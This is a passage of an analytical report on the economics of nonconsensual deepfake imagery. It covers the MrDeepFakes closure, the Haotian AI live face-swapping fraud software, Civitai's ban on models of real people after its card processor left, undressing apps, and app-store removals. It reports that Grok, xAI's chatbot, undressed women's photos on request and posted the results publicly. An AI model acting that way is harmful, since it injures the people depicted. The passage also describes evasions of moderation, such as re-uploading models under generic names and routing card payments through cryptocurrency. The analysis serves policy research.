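| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 (not significant) |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 (not significant) |

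MrDeepFakes gained an average of about 140 videos a week up to late 2023. Website A's extra posts alone outnumber that, although many of them may contain only pictures.

The study is good evidence that activity did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth. Website A's rise began in mid-March, before the vote and around when new duties under a British online safety law took effect. 4chan had only nine other sections to compare with, so even the strongest possible result had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck. AI image tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would increase activity in deepfake sections but not in ordinary pornography, even without the closure.

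Some of the demand had also moved to places where the images were free. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and judged that 86 percent asked for AI-made sexual images of a real person. The targets were mostly private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Other users made the images and posted them in the thread. A buyer who lost access to a seller who charged $87.50 could sometimes get a cruder version for free, or turn to the undressing apps and custom image models that were then spreading.

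The study measured the threat of a law more than its enforcement. It found no sign of removals on any of the three sites. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that the government seized two sexual-deepfake domains under the act in June 2026, nine months after the study's data end.

### Haotian AI: a new face on a live call

A recorded clip cannot respond to a victim on a video call. A romance scammer who uses a stranger's photos must eventually refuse to video call, hire someone who resembles the photos, or change faces live. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* described fraudsters changing faces live on Skype in 2025.

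A Chinese-speaking group, apparently based in Cambodia, sells Haotian AI, face-swapping software for fraud on live video calls. The group advertised it in Telegram channels that serve scam-compound operators, and in one ad asked how such a beautiful girl could lie. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the blockchain analysis company Elliptic had traced $3.9 million to the sellers in more than 3,500 payments, an average of roughly $1,100 each.

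404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes how journalists obtained and tested a copy in May 2026. Chongluadao, a Vietnamese anti-scam organisation whose founder helped with the investigation, published a full translation, *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026). According to the translation, the software cost $1,998 a year, plus $498 for each custom face, payable in Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The reporter sent in nine selfies and had a finished face the same day.

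The results depended on who wore the reporter's face. It looked stretched and badly fitted on one security specialist, who was sitting in a dim hotel room. On a colleague with a more similar face, it was convincing even when he pinched his cheeks and covered his eyes, although spread fingers still distorted the picture. Software may be worse than people at detecting these swaps. In a 2025 study, a widely used detector that did well on other samples classified nearly all of Haotian's as genuine. Zoom has announced a built-in detector.

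### What buyers pay for when the code is free

Tom Cross, who leads threat research at the security company GetReal, examined the program's files and found inswapper, a face-swapping model that needs only one photo and that many free programs also use. 404 Media concluded that Haotian AI was probably built on open-source tools, although it is advertised as having a research team of hundreds of programmers.

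InsightFace, the company that makes inswapper, told 404 Media that the free version is for research only and that criminal use breaks its licence. The company also sells face swapping to businesses, so lawful customers may have helped pay for a model that Haotian relies on. This is the closest the case comes to a consumer subsidy, but InsightFace has not published how much of the development those customers funded.

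Buyers mostly pay to avoid needing technical skill. During the test, a Haotian technician took control of Cross's computer remotely, switched off security features, and installed the program and the right graphics driver within minutes. The sellers then opened a private support group for the customer and explained how to use the fake camera feed in WhatsApp and Zoom. In parts of Cambodia, they also offer to install the program in person. In the cost formula, higher seller charges reduce the buyer's labour, while the share of development cost stays close to zero.

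The $498 price for a face looks like nearly pure profit. If inswapper does the swapping, a new face should need little or no training, although the sellers may spend some time adjusting it. A competent user could do all this for free, but many fraudsters lack the skill, so Haotian can charge for it. Chongluadao told the reporters that some scam compounds use free programs or write their own.

A year's licence and one face cost $2,496, or about $10 for each of 250 working days, which is a small price for an organised fraud. The buyer also needs a powerful gaming computer. The largest input is the time someone spends talking to victims, and the compounds get that labour cheaply through trafficking, not through consumer markets. *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson for the British security think tank RUSI, gives an estimate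 of 300,000 trafficked people forced to commit fraud in the compounds.

### Cutting off the marketplaces

Haotian AI was one of thousands of merchants on Huione Guarantee, a marketplace that ran through Telegram chat groups from 2021. The merchants sold stolen data, software and, above all, money laundering services. Buyers cannot sue a criminal seller who fails to deliver, so the marketplace held a deposit from each merchant and could use it to compensate buyers. Huione Guarantee handled at least $31 billion, nearly all in Tether.

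In May 2025 the US Treasury began proceedings against the marketplace's parent company, the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group, as a money laundering concern. Telegram then banned thousands of the marketplace's channels. Huione announced that it was closing, but it told merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, another Telegram marketplace, in which it owned a large stake. In October 2025 the Treasury's final rule cut Huione Group off from the US financial system.

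Tudou handled a further $14.6 billion. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study of scam software for the non-profit C4ADS, found that trading in Tudou's public groups had effectively stopped by December 2025. Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, who were pursuing the people behind a network of scam compounds. In June 2026 American investigators seized a cloud computing account that had helped run Huione Guarantee, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*.

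A third marketplace took over much of the trade. Telegram had banned it along with Huione in May 2025, but it opened new channels and now handles about $35 million a day. Asked why these channels remained, Telegram said it no longer prohibits such marketplaces, because they give Chinese users a way around limits on moving money abroad.

If all of the $14.6 billion Robinson reports for Tudou came between May and December 2025, it handled about $2 billion a month, compared with about $1 billion a month at its successor. The second closure may therefore have reduced the trade, whereas the first only moved it. But the difference may instead have gone to the dozens of smaller marketplaces Robinson mentions. Most of this trade is money laundering, so the figures show little about the market for face-swapping software.

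There is little evidence about Haotian itself. Its main Telegram channel disappeared in December 2025 when WIRED asked Telegram about it, but the sellers kept releasing updates and served a new foreign customer the next spring. They took payment directly to their own wallet rather than through a marketplace. According to Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, that wallet received just over $253,000 from January 6, 2026 until the reporters' inquiry, or around $60,000 a month. If the $3.9 million that Elliptic traced began in October 2023, when Chainalysis's records start, the earlier average was about $150,000 a month. Sales may have fallen by more than half, but Haotian has used several wallets, and some of the 2026 income may have gone to others.

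Prices are also inconclusive. An undated Frank on Fraud article, apparently from 2024, reported packages from $1,200 to $9,900. The 2026 price is within that range, but nobody has published what the older packages included. The reporters also found several competitors, at least one at a similar price, so a customer who lost access to Haotian could have replaced it.

Prosecutors might do more by going after the sellers, but they would have to prove that a seller knew its customers were running scams, or chose not to know. Erin West, a former prosecutor, told 404 Media that this makes such cases difficult. Robinson would pressure Telegram, which hosts the marketplaces, and the company behind Tether, which can freeze the wallets that hold its currency. Both could be bottlenecks, as banks were for spam sellers.

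## Civitai: what happened when the card processor left

The sellers of Haotian AI take cryptocurrency, so no card company can cut them off. Civitai, an American website where hobbyists share AI image models, relied on card payments. In May 2025 its card processor withdrew, and the same week Civitai banned all models built to depict real people. Until then, the site had been the main public source of such models, which some people used to make nonconsensual intimate imagery. The case is a fairly direct test of monetization friction, although a new federal law that same week makes the result harder to interpret.

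### How a small file adds a person to an image model

An image model turns a written description into a picture. Training a general-purpose one takes an enormous collection of captioned images and a lot of computing power. Some companies release the trained model with open weights, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and Black Forest Labs did with Flux two years later. Such a model can draw a woman in a red coat, but it usually can't draw a particular woman unless she appeared often in its training images.

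A hobbyist can add her with a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation). An image model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and ordinary retraining adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves each original table W unchanged and adds a correction, so the model uses W + BA. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product is the same size as W. A table W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they hold 16,000 in total, and training changes only those, which saves a lot of memory. The finished file is small because it contains only the corrections, and anyone with the same base model can use it.

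As with voice cloning, a small sample is enough, because the base model can already generate faces and bodies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found creators who had used as few as 20 images, though some of the most popular models used about 200. Early face-swapping programs had needed thousands. According to one tutorial, a LoRA could be trained in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which requires an expensive gaming computer rather than an ordinary laptop.

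Misusers depend heavily on what the base model's developer has already paid for. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted only 186 adult-tagged models on Civitai for that version, against 37,075 for the first version and 19,015 for a later one. Hobbyists could have trained the missing ability back in, but few bothered while the unfiltered first version was still free. This suggests that people avoid paying even a modest part of the development cost when they can get a suitable model for free, though the filter may not have prevented much misuse.

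### Who paid for Civitai

Civitai opened in 2022. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month. Investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put in more than $5 million. Users share models for art styles, clothing, scenery and fictional characters. Many also make sexual images of people who don't exist, which is lawful in many countries. Estimates of how much of the site is adult material vary widely. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* quotes one user's guess that 90 percent of the site was not safe for work, while Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, argued that less than 20 percent was rated "PG-13 or above".

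Models were free to download. Civitai made money from memberships and from Buzz, an on-site currency it sold at 1,000 units to the dollar. Users spent Buzz to generate images on the site's computers, tip model makers and offer rewards for custom work.

People who wanted models of real people contributed very little in tips. Hawkins and colleagues found that such models had earned almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips. That is about $1,500, or a hundredth of a cent for each of some 15 million downloads. Some of these people may also have bought memberships or paid to generate images. But investors and customers with other interests probably paid for most of the hosting, which is a consumer subsidy for these models.

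### Almost 35,000 models of real people

To count these models, Hawkins and colleagues collected the public details of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which were downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRAs. About half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one model, while a single account shared 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

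Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Forty-six depicted people from film and television, 25 from music, 14 from pornography and 13 from the internet, and the other two depicted mixed groups. Uploaders used the "Celebrity" tag loosely. More than 1,100 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The team also sorted 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand, drawn from both Civitai and Hugging Face, a much broader site for sharing AI models. About 2,080 depicted real people, 96 percent of them women. Only 197 of those were on Hugging Face, so Civitai had little competition from it before the ban.

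The download total doesn't measure how many people misused the models or how many fakes they made, because one person can download dozens of models and use each to make any number of images. It is also unclear how many of the models were meant for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of them "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off.

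That rule applied to what people posted on the site, not to what they did with downloaded files. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes how people used their own computers to combine a model of a real person with a model of a sex act, then posted the results elsewhere.

### Paying for a custom model

In 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer Buzz for the best custom model or image. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found that many of the first bounties were for likenesses of celebrities and influencers, and at least one was for a likeness of a private person.

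Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 15, 2023, and January 30, 2025. Most asked for LoRAs, and nearly half concerned adult material. They found 323 requests (6.7 percent) to depict real people, and 289 of those were for women. Only 24 were explicit. That is probably an undercount, because the AI model that sorted the requests rejected very explicit pictures, and the researchers had to judge many adult requests by their text alone.

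Civitai displayed a warning on some bounties for real people. Its terms allowed only work-safe images and noncommercial use, and it gave the person depicted a way to request removal. The warning appeared on 85.6 percent of the 299 work-safe requests but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3 percent), where it mattered most. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them.

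Adult bounties paid an average of $6.00 and other bounties $5.30, although some requesters privately paid extra. Custom videos on MrDeepFakes had cost far more. The comparison is rough, since the bounty averages cover all subjects, not just real people, but a LoRA can also be reused, unlike a finished video. Few people can have made models mainly for a $6 reward. Cutting off payments would therefore do little to discourage the makers, but it could seriously hurt the company that hosted their work.

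### The rule changes of April and May 2025

Civitai first changed its rules on April 23, 2025, banning depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment processors. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but it made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them.

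This did not satisfy the processor. On May 20 Civitai announced that card payments would stop on May 23. LA Weekly reports that the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content. The processor left on May 22, a day early and without warning, according to an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Customers could no longer use a card to buy Buzz or to start or renew a membership. Civitai had urged them to buy a year's membership or a large stock of Buzz before the cutoff, and said it had enough money for some months.

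Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, banned depictions of real people. The ban covered public figures and private individuals, innocent and suggestive images, and film characters played by recognizable actors, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones.

Civitai gave two reasons for the ban. The first was legislation, namely the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the deepfake provisions in the European Union's AI Act. The second was that the ban was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be completed within the week. The American law is a weaker explanation for the hurry. It covers published images, whereas the ban was mostly about models that can make them. Its 48-hour removal duty also took effect only on May 19, 2026, according to *Reminder*, a notice from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's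 trade association. Payments probably decided the timing, though the law may have made the decision easier.

The processors Civitai hoped to sign up seem to have influenced the ban more than the departing one did. When users asked why Civitai did not reverse the April rules, since the rules had failed to keep the old processor, the company answered that doing so would immediately end any chance of taking cards again.

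Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency within days, US bank transfers the following week and cards in June. In October Civitai (2025) announced that a separate, work-safe version of the site now accepted cards, while explicit images on the main site required a different type of Buzz. Sogni, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, says that Civitai moved adult content to its own site in April 2026 and accepts only cryptocurrency there. If so, users still could not pay for adult material by card about a year after the processor left.

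### Tensor.Art and Stability AI

Tensor.Art, a similar site and an obvious alternative for Civitai's users, soon announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic material and depictions of real celebrities, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The restrictions seem to have lasted. Kamachee and colleagues left Tensor.Art out of their May 2026 search of model-sharing sites because it was actively moderating its content.

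At the end of July 2025, Stability AI barred people from using its models for sexually explicit images. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its on-site image generator, as it explained in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

### What became harder to find

Many models disappeared before users could save them. Within days, Maiberg reported that one prolific maker of nonconsensual imagery was complaining about the loss, and that a volunteer archivist had said many thousands of models could not be backed up. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people in all, according to data gathered by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. This fits the earlier count reasonably well, since adding 2,400 uploads a month to the 34,439 models at the end of 2024 gives about 46,000 by late May.

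Volunteers had started organizing on Discord earlier in May, and they used a batch-transfer program to re-upload their saved copies to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported more than 5,000 of the banned models there, about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. The uploaders gave them generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity found nothing. Users had to know about a separate index that matched the files to the people they depicted.

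Most of the increase in the cost formula is therefore in labour. Before the ban, someone could type a name into Civitai, see sample images and download the model. Afterwards they had to find the index, ask in a forum or train a LoRA themselves. The ban could add no more to the cost than training a LoRA requires, which is 20 pictures and perhaps an evening's work for someone with a suitable computer and some experience. Training requires much more from someone with neither, and Civitai had been especially useful to such people.

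The ban also did not remove the copies from nearly 15 million earlier downloads. But those copies become less useful over time, because a LoRA generally works only with the base model it was made for or a close relative. As hobbyists move to newer image and video models, someone has to remake the old LoRAs for them. This supports Kamachee and colleagues in rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's restraint is pointless once others have released similar tools.

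### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the re-uploaded models. It was unclear whether the models broke the company's rules. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's content policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues pointed to a ban on content published without the consent of the people represented. Kamachee and colleagues, citing later reporting by 404 Media, write that the company was slow to act. They say some models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests, and others remained online after the removals.

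Payment companies had less leverage over Hugging Face because it stores public models for free, so a download involves no purchase that a processor could refuse. Hugging Face's investors and business customers now pay to store files that Civitai's investors and customers used to pay for.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) is the broadest measurement since then. It covers eight model-sharing sites up to May 2026 and counts 23,947 models that openly advertised a use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. The count is broad and includes models for generating copyrighted characters and sexual images of fictional people. About 12 percent of the models were still available after their original host had banned them, mainly through an archive site with no published content policy. A large batch of Civitai models appeared in that archive on April 24, 2025, one day after the first rule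 change and a month before the ban on depicting real people.

Only 935 of the models advertised a real person's likeness. The researchers searched by keyword, so they would have missed files with generic names, and they did not attempt a complete count. Even so, the contrast with 34,439 on Civitai alone suggests that openly labeled models of real people have become much rarer.

The archive also depends on few people. Wang and colleagues followed its links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face and found that 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could review that many accounts by hand, although the uploaders could open new ones.

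*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 98.7 percent of the adult models shared on 4chan came through the archive, and that the original host had deleted 63 percent of the archived models at least once. These figures exaggerate how well models survive deletion, because a model that vanished would not have turned up in the sample. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of models and other tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that users had moved there from Civitai. That connection is uncertain because the rise came two months after Civitai's ban, and because MrDeepFakes had closed less than three weeks before the ban. Since the two events were so close together, some of the growth on 4chan that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured after MrDeepFakes closed may have come from Civitai.

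Some paid work bypasses the model-sharing sites' own payment systems. Wang and colleagues describe one operation that used 668 models on three sites to advertise custom model-making and had completed 914 commissions. They don't report how many of those commissions depicted real people.

### Do card companies censor lawful work?

Many artists, game developers and civil liberties advocates object to payment companies deciding which lawful adult work people can sell. Civitai's experience gives them some good evidence. The April rules removed fictional fetishes, which involve no identifiable victim, but left up models of real women who had not consented. Processors concerned mainly with consent would have asked for the opposite. The May ban went further than protecting consent required, since it also removed harmless fan art and two models of Vladimir Putin that people might have wanted for satire.

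The removals at Steam and itch.io in July 2025 are a better test of the objection because they had little to do with deepfakes. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which owns the game store Steam, removed some adult games and prohibited content that might break the rules of payment processors and card networks. The smaller store itch.io hid all its adult works from search, including many that had nothing to do with the complaint. It later restored free works while it looked for processors willing to handle paid ones. Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions. Valve replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand, so a developer whose game disappeared had no obvious place to appeal.

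The stronger reply is that nothing else had worked at Civitai. Its rules against sexual images of real people had done little since at least 2023, and users had ignored its ban on bounties for real people. The prospect of losing card payments for good got tens of thousands of models removed within days. Another reply is that payment companies are private businesses and may choose their customers, but this is not very persuasive when two card networks handle so much of online commerce, since a seller they turn away can't easily go to a third.

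That reply justifies pressure over real people's likenesses, but not what happened at itch.io, where most of the hidden works depicted nobody real. Under the tradeoff that Anderljung and Hazell describe, it is hard to defend hiding a whole category of lawful work to reach a few games, but much easier to defend removing models of people who never consented. A narrower rule would also let people license their own likeness. When Civitai announced the ban, it said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent so that it might eventually allow models of real people again.

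## Undressing apps: app stores, sign-in services and payments

An undressing app takes a photo of a clothed person and returns a fake nude picture of them. The operator runs the model, so customers only upload a photo and don't need the suitable computer and skill that people needed to run models downloaded from Civitai. Most of these apps are websites, but others are Telegram bots or phone apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

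Dedicated undressing sites mainly sell nonconsensual intimate imagery, so the cost of misuse is mostly shared among the customers who misuse them. Legitimate markets lower that cost through the components the sites depend on. Operators start from image models that other companies developed, and they rent hosting, sign-in, advertising and card payment services that exist because lawful businesses pay for them.

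### What operators get from others

Undressing apps remove the clothed part of a photo and use an image model to fill the gap so that it matches the pose, skin and lighting around it. This technique is called inpainting, and photographers also use it to remove strangers from holiday pictures. The model generates the body based on others in its training data, so the image doesn't show the person's real body, but it can still do them serious harm.

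Operators of undressing apps seldom pay to develop their own models. They typically build on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. In December 2026 at least two leading sites were sending photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for free. Undressing apps would probably exist without such models, since DeepNude came out before them, in 2019. But DeepNude worked only on women, because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women. An operator who starts from a free general-purpose model gets better pictures, and now video, without paying for the research.

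A person could lawfully use one of these sites on their own photo, or on a partner's with the partner's agreement, but the sites make little effort to attract such customers. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of them in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* and found that 19 specialised in undressing women. Only ten mentioned that the person in the photo had to consent, three of them only in their terms of service, and none of the 20 checked for consent. Pornhub and OnlyFans verify the people in their content through identity documents, manual review or face matching, so an operator who wanted only consenting subjects could copy these methods.

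### Twenty sites in July 2024

Gibson and colleagues collected site names from campaign groups and articles that ranked the apps, until new sources turned up no new sites. They found 24 sites, 20 of which still worked in July 2024. They went through each site as a customer would, from the first screen to trying to delete an account, and recorded what it offered and charged. Two researchers classified the first ten sites separately and agreed closely. The team uploaded no photos, for ethical reasons, so the study describes what the sites advertised rather than what they delivered.

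Eighteen sites undressed people automatically. Nine also offered to put the person into a sexual scene, and five could change the person's clothes, such as into a bikini. An image cost 31 cents on average at the cheapest paid tier, ranging from 6 cents to $1. Eight sites advertised free undressing but blurred or watermarked the result until the user paid.

The average automated price, 31 cents an image, is hardly an obstacle to customers. One site instead charged $20 for a person to make each image by hand with AI tools, about 65 times as much. The difference is a rough measure of the labour that automation saves, although a person may also do better work.

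Five sites sold other businesses access to their models for $20 to $299, and one of them allowed custom watermarks. Someone could therefore open a new undressing site without training or running a model. This makes closed sites easy to replace, because their suppliers can still serve new ones.

### Why the traffic totals differ

Writing in 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, Lakatos and Mantzarlis made the first estimate of the trade's overall income. They reviewed 85 sites by hand and estimated that the sites drew 18.5 million visitors a month and earned up to $36 million a year. That works out to at most 16 cents per monthly visitor, about half the price of one image in the earlier study, so most visitors evidently pay nothing.

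Other counts vary widely. Murphy (2023) reported a figure for September 2023 from the analysis company Graphika, and ISD published a count for May 2025 before its much larger survey in 2026. Indicator has twice added up the traffic of ten leading sites, first in its 2025 review and again when the EU's ban began.

| Period | Sites | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 | 24 million visitors |
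| May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| First half of 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million visitors |
| October 2025 | 10 | More than 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million visitors |
| October 2026 | 10 | More than 38 million visits |

These figures don't form a trend. One person can make many visits, and someone who uses three sites may count as three visitors. ISD's 181 sites also include general image editors, face-swapping tools and clothes changers that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors had harmless purposes. The two October figures are the most comparable, because both come from Indicator and cover ten leading sites. They suggest that traffic nearly quadrupled in a year, but they may not cover the same ten sites.

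### Advertising, sign-in and hosting

ISD traced how people reached the ten busiest sites in its survey from December 2025 to February 2026. More than half of the 161 million visits were direct, meaning the person typed the address or used a bookmark. Search engines brought 25 percent, links on other websites 16 percent, social media 3.6 percent and display advertising 2.7 percent.

Removing advertisements would mostly hinder newcomers and do little to the largest sites. Indicator counted more than 25,000 ads for undressing tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, but found that they typically promoted smaller services, while the most popular ones relied on adult websites, paid promoters and repeat customers. Search engines matter more, since they brought about nine times as many visits as display ads. ISD found links to undressing tools on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo, whereas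 all six AI chatbots it asked for a list of such tools refused.

Many sites let customers log in with a Google account. Gibson and colleagues found this option on 12 of 20 sites in July 2024, Lakatos and Mantzarlis on 53 of 85 in 2025, and Indicator on six of ten late that year. The share stayed at around 60 percent despite the publicity. Google's service saves the operator some programming and the customer a minute or so, and it may make the site look respectable. Losing it would be a small setback for the operator, because most sites also accept an email address.

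Hosting is harder for these sites to do without. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites they studied. In ISD's survey of 181 sites, Cloudflare served 104 and Vercel served 28. ISD found no sign that these companies knew what the sites were doing. It argues that a few providers could disrupt much of the trade, but only if they act together, because operators can quickly move to another host. Many operators also run several web addresses, so losing one need not interrupt business. ISD found at least 12 groups of addresses with a common operator among the 28 sites it studied closely.

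### Card logos that lead to cryptocurrency

Operators have most clearly had to work around mainstream companies when taking payments. In July 2024, 17 of the 20 sites took cryptocurrency, eight took PayPal and seven took cards. Five took only cryptocurrency. Four sites gave a 10 to 20 percent discount for using it, which suggests that other payments cost those operators at least as much in fees, frozen money or closed accounts. Banks had taken a similar share of high-risk card payments in the spam trade.

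By early 2026 the payment options on many sites looked more conventional than they were. An automated scan by ISD detected references to the payment company Square on 39 of the 181 sites, PayPal on 20 and Visa on 19, but ISD did not check whether those companies served them. When ISD followed the payments on 28 sites, card options led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a familiar checkout page while the operator receives cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for a bank or card company to recognise what the customer is buying.

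At least four of the 28 also took Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple and Google. One large site advertised for people to pass on customers' payments through their personal accounts and promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Recruiting go-betweens on those terms is expensive, so making it harder for operators to collect payments does raise their costs.

It has not visibly raised prices. ISD found images sold for as little as $1, or 10 to 50 cents each for customers who bought credits. These prices overlap with the 2024 range, although the samples differ and the products have improved. Operators seem able to absorb the extra cost, perhaps because each additional image costs them little to make. One site claimed to have paid promoters more than $2.6 million at commissions of up to 40 percent, which would mean at least $6.5 million in sales to customers the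 promoters brought in.

Losing card payments also gives these operators less reason to change than it gave Civitai. Civitai could delete its models of real people and still have a business to offer a new processor, while a dedicated undressing site that removed its undressing tool would have almost nothing left to sell.

### Removals from Apple's and Google's stores

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested apps in Google Play and Apple's App Store in January 2026. Its report *Broken Promises* lists 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could undress women in images. Thirty-eight were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic put their lifetime totals at more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $35 million.

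These totals are far larger than the estimate for the websites, but the websites' $36 million is for one year, while the apps' $117 million covers all their sales to date, including sales for harmless edits. Many apps that can undress people are sold for other purposes. In a working paper described by Indicator, researchers from Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and got 109 of them to produce sexual fakes. The seller of one such app recommended it for making friends laugh. Lawful customers help pay for apps like these, so the consumer subsidy is probably larger in the app stores than on the dedicated sites.

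After the January study, CNBC reported that Apple had removed 28 apps and later restored two, and that Google had suspended several, according to techyes. In April the watchdog, Tech Transparency Project, examined the stores' search results. Its *Dangerous by Design* reports that about 40 percent of the apps that appeared in both stores' results could show women nude or scantily clad, and that the stores' autocomplete suggestions and ads led to more of them. Engadget's *Apple and Google are reportedly pointing users to 'nudify' apps* puts the new counts at 18 apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, with 483 million downloads and about $122 million in revenue.

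The two studies must have covered different sets of apps, because lifetime downloads cannot fall and the total dropped from 705 million to 483 million. The lower counts therefore don't show that the first removals worked. The totals shouldn't be added together either, since some apps may appear in both studies. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that Apple removed 15 of the apps from the April study and Google removed seven.

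ISD's searches come closer to a before-and-after test. In March 2026 ISD found numerous undressing apps in both stores, and in June it found none using the same search terms. This is good evidence that openly advertised apps became harder to find. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because these searches would miss a photo editor whose listing never mentions undressing. A misuser now has to learn from a forum which ordinary app can undress photos, which takes a little more work.

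### Grok in January 2026

At the end of December 2025, many people on the social network X began asking Grok to undress women. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot made by xAI and built into X, and it could edit pictures that other people had posted. A user only had to reply to a woman's photo with an instruction, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly, where she and her followers could see it. Users needed no separate app and, at first, no paid account. xAI had built the model for ordinary conversation and image editing, so the people who misused it paid almost nothing toward its cost.

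X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, and xAI added safeguards against undressing edits on January 14. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most appeared between the end of December and January 11, while about 33,000 appeared in February and 15,000 in March. If the peak lasted two weeks, requests fell by about 97 percent, from an average of at least 15,000 a day during the peak to roughly 500 a day in March.

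The restrictions came only five days apart, so the count can't be used to work out how much of the fall each one caused. Press attention peaked at the same time and probably drew in people who were curious or wanted to provoke, many of whom would have lost interest anyway. ISD counted requests rather than images, and Grok appeared to have stopped making the images by the time ISD tested it, so the remaining requests in March were mostly failed attempts.

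The two restrictions also raise the cost of misuse in different ways. A paid tier adds a fee and links the account to a payment, but a subscriber can still make any number of images. Reliable refusals stop almost every attempt, even by users who pay. The safeguards are therefore the more likely reason volume stayed low after January. They did not remove earlier pictures, some of which ISD could still find on X in late March. The figures also do not show how many users moved to dedicated sites.

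### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and suits against operators

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing, so it raises the expected penalty for posting a fake but not for keeping one or selling the tools. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that fail to remove a reported image within 48 hours have faced penalties of $53,088 per violation (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*).

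Hindi also describes research that found X removed AI-made nudes far more quickly when people reported them under copyright law than under X's own rules. A legal duty backed by financial penalties might therefore shorten how long an image stays up. Platforms did at least prepare for that duty. By the deadline, Indicator found some way to report such images on 15 of the 16 services it checked.

The law had no visible early effect on the undressing sites. Two weeks after it passed, Indicator found ten of them still using mainstream platforms to reach customers or collect money. The ten leading sites that Indicator tracked had 4 percent more visits in October 2025 than in April, just before the law was signed, and traffic to one of them more than doubled. These figures predate the removal duty, so they reflect only the criminal ban on publishing.

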